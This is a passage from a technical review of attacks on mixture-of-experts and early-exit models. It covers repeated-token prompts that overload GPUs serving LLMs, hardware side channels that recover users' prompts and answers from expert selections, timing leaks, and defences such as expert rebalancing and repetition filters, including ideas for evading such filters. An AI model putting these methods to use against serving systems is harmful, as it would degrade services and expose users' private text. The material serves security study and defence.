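Adding GPUs does not raise the maximum forever. If the model has n experts per layer, E_d equals n/D, and once that is k or less the formula simplifies to n/k. Mixtral reaches its limit of 4 on four GPUs, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reaches 16 on 16 GPUs. (This is the same n/k at which an expert's buffer becomes too large to overflow. Both numbers describe what happens when every token picks the same expert.)

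When every token picks the same k experts, the imbalance also has a minimum. Each of those experts has to process all T tokens. Even if they sit on k different GPUs, each of those GPUs has T assignments, compared with an even share of kT/D, where D is the number of GPUs. The imbalance is then D/k, the lowest that any arrangement of whole experts can achieve when there are more GPUs than chosen experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 GPUs, the minimum is 4. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, it is also 4, which equals the maximum. For a model that picks only one expert per token, the minimum and maximum are both D.

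### Delays on a local server

Huang and colleagues ran 13 models with vLLM on A800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market. Each batch contained 16,384 tokens, with attack prompts making up either half or all of the text. The table compares TTFT for these batches with TTFT for normal prompts. GPT-OSS is a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI.

| Model | GPUs | Maximum imbalance | TTFT compared with normal |
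|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 8 | 4 | up to 2.48 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 8 | 1.22 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 16 | 2.15 times |
| GPT-OSS | 8 | 8 | about 1.2 times |

All the delays fall well short of the maximum, and the models with higher maxima on eight GPUs slowed down less. The main reason is that the attacker can't choose the experts or see which GPUs hold them. The repeated token determines which eight of Qwen3's experts run, and those eight are extremely unlikely to all be on the same one of eight GPUs. If they were scattered at random, the busiest GPU would hold about 2.5 of them on average, or 2.5 times the even share, rather than the maximum of 8 times.

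On 32 GPUs, the busiest GPU would hold only about 1.5 of the chosen experts. An even split would put a quarter of an expert on each GPU, so the busiest GPU has about 6 times its even share, an imbalance of about 6. The attack gets stronger with more GPUs even though the attacker is no better at targeting a single GPU.

An attacker with a copy of an open model could probably do better than this average. Serving software places experts on GPUs in numerical order by default, so the attacker could search the vocabulary for tokens that the router sends to experts with neighbouring numbers. The router would have to do this with the same token in many layers to make much difference.

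Placement cannot explain the shortfall for Mixtral on eight GPUs, where each expert has its own GPU. One reason for the shortfall is that the time spent on attention does not grow. Another is that the table measures delays relative to normal prompts, whose load is also uneven, as *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) reports.

The load can be very uneven even without an attack. In *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026) divided GPT-OSS-20B's 32 experts among eight GPUs and gave the model maths questions with worked answers. In the most uneven layer, one GPU had 30 to 35% of the load, which is 2.4 to 2.8 times the even share of 12.5%. A repeated token whose experts are randomly scattered among the GPUs would give the busiest GPU about 3 times the even share, so the attack would add very little in such a layer.

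Sending a larger share of assignments to one GPU does not guarantee a long delay. When the attacker knows which experts each GPU holds, the tampered router that Zhang and colleagues built sends 94.5% of assignments to one of four GPUs, but the 99th-percentile time to first token (TTFT) rises by a factor of only 1.43.

Other users' text also dilutes the attack. Suppose attack prompts make up a fraction *a* of the batch and alone would give the busiest GPU *R* times the load it would have under an even split. If the other text spreads evenly, the busiest GPU has *aR* + (1 − *a*) times the even load. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, this multiple is 2.5 when attack prompts make up half the batch and 1.3 when they make up a tenth. An attacker therefore has to supply a large part of the traffic, though long prompts make this easier, since a single prompt of 16,384 tokens would fill a batch of the size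 tested.

### How many answers would arrive late

Huang and colleagues also estimated how many requests would miss a TTFT deadline that 99% normally meet, but they did not observe this on a running service. They assumed that the logarithm of TTFT follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an attack makes every request s times as slow, the share that still arrives on time is

Φ(2.33 − ln(s) / σ)

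Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ(2.33) is 99%. σ measures how much TTFT varies between requests. Huang and colleagues estimated σ from prompt lengths in two collections of real requests and got 0.74 for BurstGPT and 1.65 for ShareGPT.

For Mixtral, s is 2.48 and ln(s) is about 0.91. With BurstGPT's σ, the share of answers that arrive on time is Φ(2.33 − 1.23) = Φ(1.10), or 86.4%, so late answers rise from 1% to 13.6%. With ShareGPT's σ, only 3.8% are late, because ShareGPT's prompt lengths vary so much that a deadline 99% of requests meet leaves most of them ample time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, the same calculation gives 2.0% late answers with BurstGPT's σ and 1.4% with ShareGPT's.

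The estimate could be too high, because it applies the slowdown to every request, which requires the attacker to keep hostile text in every batch. It could also be too low, because it ignores queueing. On a server already close to its limit, batches that take 22% longer could make a queue grow for as long as the attack lasts, which would delay requests by much more than 22%.

### The test on commercial services

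Huang and colleagues also sent prompts to commercial services through their programming interfaces (APIs). They tested each model with 100 attack prompts and 100 normal ones, all 20,000 tokens long. They requested only one output token so that the response time would be close to the TTFT, and varied the attack prompts so that the service could not reuse stored results. No service rejected any of the attack prompts.

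For the MoE models, the attack made TTFT at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long. These figures are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, so the averages are higher. The table gives some examples, along with two dense models that the January 2026 version of the paper includes for comparison.

| Model | Normal TTFT (seconds) | TTFT under attack (seconds) | Ratio of averages | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
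| Kimi-Linear | 2.1 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 5.3 | 25.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.6 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B (dense) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (dense) | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Most of the MoE results show much larger slowdowns than the local ones. GPT-OSS slowed by a factor of about 1.2 on eight local GPUs and at least 2.4 here. The contrast is sharper for Moonshot AI's Kimi-Linear, which slowed by only 7% on eight GPUs in the January version, where the expert computation was timed separately.

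Huang and colleagues suggest that the providers spread these models over more than eight GPUs. That fits Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose lower bound is close to the 2.15 they measured on 32 GPUs. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough to run on one GPU, in which case there would be no other GPUs to delay.

More GPUs cannot explain Mixtral's 4.9-fold rise in average TTFT, because its maximum imbalance is 4 on any number of GPUs and a whole request should slow down by less than that. The lower bound of the rise is 3.1, which is below 4, so the excess may be chance. If it isn't, something other than routing slowed these requests.

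Dense models have no experts to overload, yet the dense model Llama-3-8B also took longer to answer the repetitive prompts, by a factor of at least 1.16. Huang and colleagues describe this ratio as close to 1, but a lower bound above 1 suggests a real difference. The providers may have had stored results for some of the normal prompts, or been busier when the attack prompts arrived. They may also have limits or safety checks that treat long repetitive text differently. Without knowing the hardware, the batching and the other traffic, an outsider cannot separate these effects from those of an overloaded GPU.

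For the same reason, the test is weak evidence about how a hidden model works. The January version reports lower bounds of 1.8 to 3.0 for three ChatGPT models and concludes that they are probably MoE models. But the comparison includes only two dense models, and one of them also slowed down.

The API test measured the delay of the attacker's own requests. Huang and colleagues stayed within the rate limits and did not try to disrupt the services, so it is unknown how long other customers would have waited.

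### Moving experts between GPUs

The delay depends on which experts share a GPU, so operators could try to arrange them better. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's load balancer by attacking after it had arranged the experts using only normal conversations, and again after it had rearranged them using a mixture of normal and attack prompts. They compared both arrangements with a fixed one based on their scan of the vocabulary. To make the fixed arrangement, they took the experts in order of vulnerability and assigned each to the GPU with the least total vulnerability among those that still had room.

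They calculated the loads from the routers' choices and did not measure processing times. Their score is the average share of a prompt's tokens that the experts on the busiest GPU receive. Multiplying this score by n/k gives the load on that GPU as a multiple of the even share, which is easier to compare with the limits above.

| Model | GPUs | Balancer saw normal traffic | Balancer also saw the attack | Vulnerable experts spread out | Lowest possible |
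|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

A balancer given only normal traffic was hardly better than random placement of the experts. For Qwen3, random placement would give about 2.5 on 8 GPUs, 4.0 on 16, 6.2 on 32 and 9.7 on 64. The balancer separates experts that are busy in normal use, which are not necessarily the ones that repeated tokens are routed to. Giving the balancer attack traffic helped only a little.

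Spreading the vulnerable experts worked much better on small groups of GPUs. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs, it lowered the concentration by 36.7% compared with the default arrangement. It adds no work while the model is running, since the operator scans the vocabulary once and then leaves the experts where they are. On larger groups, the improvement is limited because the concentration can't fall below D/k. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 GPUs, the fixed arrangement nearly reaches that minimum, but the busiest GPU still has eight times its even share. For Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model that picks one expert per token, moving that expert only changes which GPU is overloaded.

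To get below this minimum, the server has to divide a single expert's tokens among several GPUs. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that does this separately for every batch. After the routers assign tokens to experts, the method counts each expert's tokens and sets a limit on how many each GPU will process. It sends the excess to the least busy GPUs, along with a copy of the expert's weights. The model's output does not change, because the same experts process the same tokens.

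In the most concentrated tests, on a layer with 128 experts, this method was up to about five times as fast as ordinary expert parallelism. The two ran at similar speeds when the load was even. Nguyen and colleagues created the concentration artificially, for instance by sending 95% of the tokens to one expert, and did not test hostile prompts. Still, the load looks much like the one RepetitionCurse produces, and the method doesn't depend on what caused the imbalance.

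Copying weights takes time, so the method copies them only when processing the tokens locally would take longer. That may limit its use for Mixtral, whose experts have roughly 180 million parameters each, compared with about 5 million in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The method also keeps memory use steady. With ordinary expert parallelism, Nguyen and colleagues found that concentration could raise a GPU's peak memory use up to fourfold, enough to crash a server with little spare memory. Huang and colleagues expect a delay instead of a crash, because engines such as vLLM process an excessive load in sequence. They report no test designed to exhaust a GPU's memory.

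An operator could also use smaller groups of GPUs. On eight GPUs, a repeated token cannot give any GPU more than eight times its even share, however many experts the model has. But each GPU in a small group holds more of the model, which leaves less memory for users' requests. The operator could instead split every expert across all the GPUs so that they always share the work equally, though Huang and colleagues consider this inefficient for MoE models. A capacity limit like the one He and colleagues tested would also shorten the wait, but it would drop tokens.

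### Whether a repetition filter would be enough

A prompt that repeats one token 20,000 times is easy to recognise. Huang and colleagues tested whether such prompts could be identified by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty. They measured perplexity with the dense model Llama-3-8B on prompts of 50 to 8,192 tokens. Attack prompts averaged between 1.08 and 1.98, code between 3.8 and 11.8, and ordinary conversation between 9.4 and 76.4.

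They argue that a filter is impractical because it would also reject legitimate code. Their averages do not support this, since the lowest average for code is almost twice the highest for an attack prompt. Some individual files may be far more predictable than the average, so an operator would need to see the whole range before choosing a threshold. Their stronger objection is that running a second language model on every request uses GPU memory and delays the answer, even though the filter is meant to prevent delays.

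But the server could detect this attack without a language model by counting the different tokens in each prompt, since it already splits prompts into tokens. A long prompt made almost entirely of one token would stand out. Some harmless prompts would too, such as a spreadsheet full of empty cells, so it might be better to process suspicious prompts separately than to refuse them.

A filter this simple would probably stop RepetitionCurse as published, but an attacker might fool a crude filter by alternating between two tokens or repeating a whole sentence. Different tokens have different vectors and may go to different experts, so the attacker could no longer rely on the identical routing that makes the attack so easy. Nobody appears to have published a test of overload prompts designed to get past a repetition filter.

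An attacker with the model's weights could search for varied tokens that are still routed to the same experts. Hayes and colleagues did something similar to fill an expert's buffer, but they needed fewer than half of their tokens to reach that expert. A long delay would require a much stronger concentration in many layers. The attacker could overload different GPUs in different layers, though, because the delays add up wherever they occur.

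Ordinary text on a single subject may be a simpler way to get past a filter. The varied, legitimate maths problems that Nguyen and colleagues used still gave one GPU more than twice its even share of the load in the most uneven layer. Sending many such prompts would probably slow a server less than repeated tokens do, but a filter could not block them without also blocking customers who want help with maths.

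## Reading prompts from hardware traces of expert use

Ordinary prompts also load some experts more than others, in a pattern that depends on the words in the prompt. Ding, Xu and colleagues used this pattern in *MoEcho* to identify the illness in a templated health record with 99.8% accuracy and to recover up to 92.8% of the tokens in a model's answers. Unlike the tie-break attack on expert-choice routing, which needs no access to the hardware, this attack requires a program on the victim's machine, but the attacker does not have to put any text into the victim's batch.

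A dense model multiplies every token's vector by the same weights in the same order, so two prompts of equal length put almost the same load on the hardware, whatever words they contain. In an MoE layer, however, the words determine which weights the hardware reads from memory and how long each expert runs.

Dense models leak in other ways. A model turns each token into a vector by reading one row of a large table, and *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier attack that recovered prompts and answers by watching these reads. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022) found that timing can reveal an image's class even in ordinary classifiers, because some branches in the software take longer than others.

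### Expert load and expert sequence

During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and, on a single device, runs the experts one after another. An observer can see how many tokens each expert processes but not which ones. Ding and colleagues call this the expert load:

L_i = Σ S_{i,t}, over all tokens t in the prompt

S_{i,t} is 1 if the router picks expert i for token t and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks two per token. If three tokens go to experts 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 3, the load is (3, 0, 2, 1).

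During decoding, the model processes one new token at a time, so an observer can see which experts run for each token. This record, called the expert sequence, reveals much more. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the main model in the experiments, has 26 MoE layers and picks 6 of 64 experts in each. A single layer allows about 75 million different sets of six, although the router does not use them equally often.

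Both traces reflect meaning to some extent. The load differed significantly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

### Observing the experts from another program

In the profiling phase, which involves no spying, the attacker runs a copy of the model on known text, records the true traces with added code, and trains a classifier to link traces to text. In the attack phase that follows, the attacker measures the hardware while the victim uses the model, converts the measurements into estimated traces, and gives them to the classifier.

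On a CPU, the attacker's program must run on the same core as the model. To estimate how many tokens each expert processes, the program repeatedly reads its own data into the core's caches (small, fast memories) and times each read. The reads slow down when the model uses the caches heavily, which shows when each expert starts and stops. An expert with more tokens runs for longer.

To find the expert sequence, the attacker's program asks the operating system to move one page of each expert's weights out of memory. After the model generates a token, the program times a read of each page. Reads are fast for the experts that ran, because the model has already brought their pages back into memory. This works only if the attacker and the victim share the model's pages in memory.

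On a GPU, Nvidia's profiling tool Nsight shows how many parallel threads each expert uses, which reveals the expert's load. To find the sequence of experts, the attacker fills the TLB, a store of recently used memory addresses, with unrelated addresses and later checks which experts' addresses have returned. Neighbouring experts share TLB entries, which causes errors. In one layer, experts 60, 62 and 63 ran, but the attack also reported expert 61.

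| Channel | Trace | Match with the true trace | Match with three competing workloads | Slowdown of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU caches | Load | Correlation of 0.901 | Not reported | 1.2% |
| GPU profiling tool | Load | Correlation of 0.993 | Not reported | 7.9% |
| CPU memory pages | Sequence | 99.2% | 81.4% | 4.4% |
| GPU address store (TLB) | Sequence | 94.3% | 68.3% | 5.0% |

Ding and colleagues argue that other workloads would not disturb the two load channels, since each core has its own caches and Nsight labels the work of each process. The competing workloads were separate processes running the same model. A server that batches different users together would be harder to attack. If routing were even, 16 users' tokens would activate about 51 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 64 experts in every layer, and the attacker would see all the users' activations mixed together.

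### What the load reveals about a prompt

The prompts came from synthetic health records with 116 possible illnesses, so a random guess would be right 0.9% of the time. The attacker profiled 8,000 prompts and tested the classifier on 2,000 others. The table shows how often the classifier predicted the right illness when given the true expert load. TinyMixtral is a small version of Mixtral with four experts per layer.

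| Prompts | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE | TinyMixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, about 50 tokens | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, about 150 tokens | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |
| Known template, about 50 tokens | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Known template, about 150 tokens | 97.9% | 96.0% | 53.8% |
| Template not used in profiling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |

With a known template, only a few words change between prompts, so almost every difference in load comes from the private details. In free text, load also differs for reasons unrelated to those details. The free text tested here was probably easier than real prompts would be, because a language model wrote all of it.

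Ding and colleagues conclude that short prompts leak more, since private words make up a larger share of them. The results for blood type fit this conclusion, as the attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite identified it in 45.7% of short free texts and 26.6% of long ones. But in free text, the two larger models leaked the illness more often when the prompt was long. A longer description may mention more symptoms, which would also point to the illness.

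The full attack, using traces from the hardware, was tested only on the short templates. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it identified the right illness 99.8% of the time on both the CPU and the GPU, compared with 99.9% from true traces. There is no such result for free text, where errors in the measured load might matter more.

### Answers and images

To reconstruct answers, the attacker used a simple classifier (logistic regression) that guesses each token from the experts that ran for it. With true traces from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the classifier recovered 93.6% of tokens in answers to general writing requests, 91.5% in medical answers and 91.9% in financial ones. The full attack, tested on the writing requests, recovered 92.8% of tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU, where the measured expert sequence contained more errors.

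Many mistakes, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse", hardly changed the meaning. Others changed details an eavesdropper might want. The year 1999 became 1989, and the Four Seasons Hotel became the "Sixhour Hotel".

The attacker also needs profiling data that resembles the victim's conversations. A classifier trained on one of the three collections recovered only 68 to 86% of tokens in the others. Training on all three raised this to at least 91%, but running the model to collect the traces took 193 hours. Profiling 10,000 prompts for the illness attack took about one hour.

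The image attacks used true traces from DeepSeek-VL2, a vision-language model, and photographs of celebrities. From the expert load, a classifier picked the right person out of 300 in 25.0% of cases (chance is 0.3%) and had the right person among its top five guesses in 54.4% (chance is 1.7%). It also judged 40 yes-or-no attributes with an average accuracy of 85%, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. For baldness, for example, always answering "no" would be right for most photographs. In another test, the load helped an image generator fill in the masked part of a face.

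### Reconstructing text from expert selections alone

A better decoder can also use the surrounding tokens. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) assumed that the attacker already has the true expert selections and asked how much text could be recovered from them. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, which activates 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, on 100 million tokens of web text in chunks of 32 tokens.

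A small network that processed each token's expert selections separately recovered 63.1% of tokens in new text. A transformer that processed the selections for all 32 tokens together recovered 91.2%, and the right token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time.

A rough count shows why so much text can be recovered. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, or about 15.1 bits, so 24 layers could carry at most about 363 bits per token. The router doesn't use all the sets equally, so Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the selections carry at most 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes no more than 17.6 bits. Much of the information in the selections is repeated between layers or describes the context, but there is still plenty of room to identify the token.

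This repetition also makes the attack more robust to noise. Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the selections with random experts and found that reconstruction got worse but remained possible. Each token has 4 × 24 = 96 selections, so corrupting 10% of them would leave about 86 intact. With real measurement errors, the GPU attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite identified 94.3% of the experts correctly, and token recovery fell from 93.6% to 82.5%.

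Nuriyev and Kulp describe the earlier results from logistic regression as limited, but the numbers are hard to compare. Ding and colleagues' classifier recovered more than 90% of tokens without using context, on a model with more experts and on answers written by a language model. Nuriyev and Kulp used web text, which is more varied, partly because it contains passwords and other unpredictable strings.

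Nuriyev and Kulp also assume an attacker who sees more about the prompt than the hardware channels in MoEcho reveal. During prefill, those channels show only each expert's total load, but the transformer decoder needs the expert selections for every token. A malicious company that runs some of a model's layers for someone else could see these selections directly, but only for those layers. Nuriyev and Kulp tested the decoder only with selections from all 24 layers, and they did not test it on a different model or measure its accuracy on longer texts.

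### Response times of early-exit networks

An early-exit network can leak information to someone who isn't running a program on the server. Later exits take longer, so the response time shows roughly where an input left the network. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who is a customer of the service, shares a network with the victim, and can time the victim's encrypted traffic. The attacker first submits images with known labels and trains a small model to predict the label from the response time.

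Researchers tested six networks that exit early, skip layers or pass difficult images to larger models. They grouped the response times to see whether some were more revealing than others. The table shows the most revealing group for several networks. It also includes AlexNet, which does the same work for every image, as a comparison.

| Network and private attribute | Share of images in the group | Correct guesses in the group | Correct guesses for all images | Chance |
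|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANet, skin mole benign or malignant | 23% | 95% | 72% | 50% |
| MSDNet, skin mole benign or malignant | 21% | 89% | 68% | 50% |
| Shallow-Deep Network, age group from a face | 5% | 94% | 43% | 33% |
| BlockDrop, class of a CIFAR-10 photograph | 5% | 99% | 26% | 10% |
| AlexNet, skin mole benign or malignant | 100% | 47% | 47% | 50% |

Images of benign moles tended to leave the network at the first exit, so a quick answer suggested that the mole was benign. The paper's headline figure, a 9.89-fold improvement over guessing, comes from BlockDrop's most revealing group of images. Across all images, the improvement was about 2.6-fold.

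The attack on RANet also worked over the internet, with the server about 700 miles away. The most revealing group again held 23% of images, and 86% of guesses for that group were correct. However, Akinsanya and Brennan averaged ten timings of each image to build their timing data, while a real victim might send an image only once. Their server also processed requests one at a time. In a batch, a request's response time could depend on other users' images.

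A network that splits its layers between a small device and the cloud has a similar weakness, because the device contacts the server only when an image fails to exit early. According to *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (2023), an eavesdropper can detect this contact even in encrypted traffic and use it to guess the network's predictions more than 1.85 times as accurately as chance.

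Whoever supplies the network can make the leak much worse. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to be confident at one chosen exit only when an image had a particular property, and to be unsure about such images at all earlier exits. One network recognised faces but also sent 79% of the test images of white men to the chosen exit. Of all the images that left there, 96% showed white men.

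Across ten properties, the average F1 score, which combines those two kinds of percentage, was 0.73. The best methods for reading the same properties from untampered networks averaged 0.25. This suggests that an ordinary early-exit network reveals little about properties unrelated to its task. *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) also points out that not all adaptive networks leak, but someone who can influence the training may be able to create a leak.

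### Leaks about the training data

Exits can also help an attacker find out whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference). For a hospital's model, this could reveal that someone was a patient. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) describes an attack that works out the network's exits, then adds each input's exit depth to an existing membership attack. Exit depth probably helps because networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on.

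It improved attacks that use only the predicted label or the confidence scores much more than it improved attacks that use gradients, which already include detailed information from inside the network. Response times may therefore undo some of the protection an operator gains by hiding the scores to prevent membership inference.

*Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an MoE model (training it further on a smaller dataset) leaves lasting patterns of expert use that an attacker can recover through ordinary queries.

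### Isolation and its limits

The simplest protection against MoEcho is to keep other customers' programs off the same core and GPU, and to restrict access to profiling tools, precise timers and the command that moves memory pages. Restricting these tools has few drawbacks, but Ding and colleagues warn that strictly isolating shared resources could reduce performance substantially. Isolation also loses the savings that come from sharing hardware.

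Isolation does not necessarily protect a user from the machine's owner. Jo and colleagues attacked a model inside an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine, which encrypts its memory to keep the host from reading it. The model ran on PowerInfer, software that skips the weights of inactive neurons. The host can't read the weights, but it can block access to their memory pages and record which pages the model tries to access.

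The attacker could reconstruct the text by watching just 100 neurons in the first layer. For each position, the attacker used a copy of the model to rank the likely next tokens and took the first one that would activate the same neurons. The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that equals 1 for identical texts. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%. The tested models included dense ones such as Llama-2-7B, so the leak came from skipping computation and did not require experts.

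Tian and colleagues likewise identified exits with more than 99% accuracy inside protected hardware. The time differences between exits were larger there than on an ordinary GPU, so the protection made the measurement easier.

### Constant time, shuffling and noise

Constant-time execution makes a program take the same time for every input. Shukla and colleagues could apply it to a single branching operation, but an early-exit network is designed to take less time on some inputs. The operator can run every layer for every input, which loses the whole saving, or let the network exit early and hold the answer until a full run would have finished. The second option still saves computation, but users no longer get faster answers.

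Equal response times may also fail to hide an early exit from a program on the same processor. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026) describes an attack on the matrix-multiplication unit in Intel processors, which powers down when idle. Padding a short run with dummy instructions can leave the unit idle, and the delay when it restarts can reveal that the network stopped early. Dummy matrix multiplications might prevent this, but they would use up the energy that the early exit saved.

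Hiding an MoE model's choice of experts completely means running every expert on every token, which multiplies the expert work by n/k, or about 11 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 32 for Mistral Large 4. An operator could instead pad each expert's load to a smaller fixed size, but the layer would have to drop or redirect any tokens beyond that size, and users would again compete for places.

Ding and colleagues also suggest running the experts in random order. That would disrupt the cache channel, which identifies experts by when they run, but probably not the channels that identify them by their place in memory. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest periodically renumbering the experts. An attacker might work out the new numbering from how often each expert runs, a method Nuriyev and Kulp propose for experts on different GPUs.

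Adding noise to the router would make traces less reliable, but it would also send tokens to less suitable experts. Judging by TinyMixtral, using fewer, more general experts might also help, but it would sacrifice the specialisation that makes large MoE models efficient. Neither paper measures how much protection these changes to the model would give or how much they would reduce its quality.

Akinsanya and Brennan measured one trade-off. When they relaxed RANet's exit thresholds so that more images left early, the attacker's accuracy on the most revealing group fell from 95% to 75%. The network took 38 seconds instead of 49 for the same test, but its own accuracy fell from 87.0% to 84.1%. Over all images, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 68% (72% in the paper's main table) to 66%, so relaxing the thresholds mostly removed the few very confident guesses.

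The easiest precaution is for operators to protect their own records of expert selections. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting these records as if they were the users' text, including when returning or exporting them. Load balancing requires only each expert's total over many requests, so an operator can usually discard the selections for individual tokens.

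## Adversarial images and the robustness of routed classifiers

Small changes to an image can make any classifier give a wrong answer. In an MoE classifier, they can also change which experts run, which gives the attacker a second way to succeed. Experiments since 2022 suggest that this does not necessarily make the classifier easier to fool, but some of the best robustness figures come from attacks that failed to find much more damaging changes.

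### How a switch can flip the answer

Suppose a router picks expert 1 when an input x is below 0.5 and expert 2 otherwise. Near that boundary, expert 1 gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and expert 2 gives it 0.2. Moving x from 0.499 to 0.501 then changes the answer. If expert 2 gave "cat" 0.88 instead, the same switch would hardly matter. The damage depends on how much the experts' outputs differ for inputs near the routing boundary.

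Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analysed this with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast a function's output can change. It is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖, for all inputs x and x′

If the correct class scores 0.4 higher than the runner-up and that difference has a Lipschitz constant of 10, no change to the image smaller than 0.04 can alter the predicted class.

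A jump like the one from 0.9 to 0.2 has no finite L, because it happens over an arbitrarily small distance. Puigcerver and colleagues therefore analysed a smooth model, in which every expert runs and the router only sets the weights g_i. The model's constant is at most

max L_i + max ‖Σ g_i(x) e_i(x) (s_i − s̄(x))‖

L_i is the constant of expert i, e_i(x) is its output, s_i is the vector the router uses to score it, and s̄ is the weighted average of those vectors. The first term comes from the steepest expert and the second from shifts in the weights.

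With two experts, the second term at a given input is g_1 g_2 |e_1 − e_2| ‖s_1 − s_2‖. If the router weights the experts equally and ‖s_1 − s_2‖ is 40, expert outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.25 × 0.7 × 40 = 7, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.88 give only 0.2. The term also shrinks when the router puts most of its weight on one expert. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, even outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give less than 0.3.

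### When experts are less sensitive than a dense model

Splitting the data between experts can also lower each expert's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input. Suppose one group of inputs varies only along a first axis, where the target rises by 3 per unit, and another varies only along a second axis, where it rises by 4 per unit. A dense linear model needs the weights (3, 4) to fit both groups, so its Lipschitz constant is √(9 + 16) = 5. Two linear experts, one for each group, can fit the same data with constants of 3 and 4.

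Puigcerver and colleagues prove that if the data lies in E mutually orthogonal groups, each group has its own expert, and the experts have equal Lipschitz constants, then each expert's constant is 1/√E of the dense model's. With 32 experts, a dense model that needs about the same compute to run would have a Lipschitz constant about 5.7 times as large.

The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap, and it can reverse. For example, if inputs of 1 and −1 both have a target of 1, separate experts fit them with slopes of 1 and −1. A single linear model without a constant term fits them with a slope of 0. It has the smaller Lipschitz constant, but only because it predicts 0 for every input.

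The theorem also assumes that the experts are linear and the routing is fixed in advance, so it does not cover an attacker who tries to switch an input to a different expert. Experiments would have to test whether the advantage holds in a real classifier.

### Tests on ImageNet

Puigcerver and colleagues compared V-MoE, which ran 2 of 32 experts for each token, with two dense vision transformers. They trained all three on Google's private JFT-300M image collection, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The smaller dense model used 8.9 GFLOPs per image and had an error rate of 19.3% on unaltered ImageNet images. V-MoE used 12.4 GFLOPs and had an error rate of 17.8%, while the larger dense model used 17.9 GFLOPs and had an error rate of 17.2%.

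"On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts" tested the models against 40 steps of PGD, with a range of limits on the change to each pixel value. V-MoE made fewer errors than the smaller dense model over a wide range of these limits, and the larger dense model roughly matched it. The ranking was the same under 100 steps of AutoPGD, a stronger version that adjusts its own step sizes. At a limit of 0.001, PGD raised the smaller dense model's error rate on JFT-300M from 60.7% to 74.4%, and AutoPGD raised it to 75.7%.

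The paper's abstract claims greater robustness than dense models that use the same amount of computation, but V-MoE used 39% more arithmetic than the smaller dense model. The comparison with the larger dense model favours V-MoE more, since that model needed 44% more arithmetic than V-MoE for similar results. V-MoE was also more accurate than the smaller model before any attack, which may partly explain its lead over that model under attack.

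V-MoE kept its lead after adversarial training on images altered by up to 8 of 255 levels. This training raised the error on unaltered images to 49.8% for V-MoE and 51.7% for the smaller dense model.

The attacks often changed the routing. For each token, Puigcerver and colleagues divided the number of experts chosen both before and after the attack by the number chosen at either time. A token that moves from experts 3 and 7 to experts 3 and 9 scores 1/3. They defined the rate of change as one minus the average score. In one early layer, it reached about 0.2 under PGD and 0.5 under AutoPGD. A rate of 0.5 would result if three quarters of the tokens swapped one of their two experts and the rest kept both.

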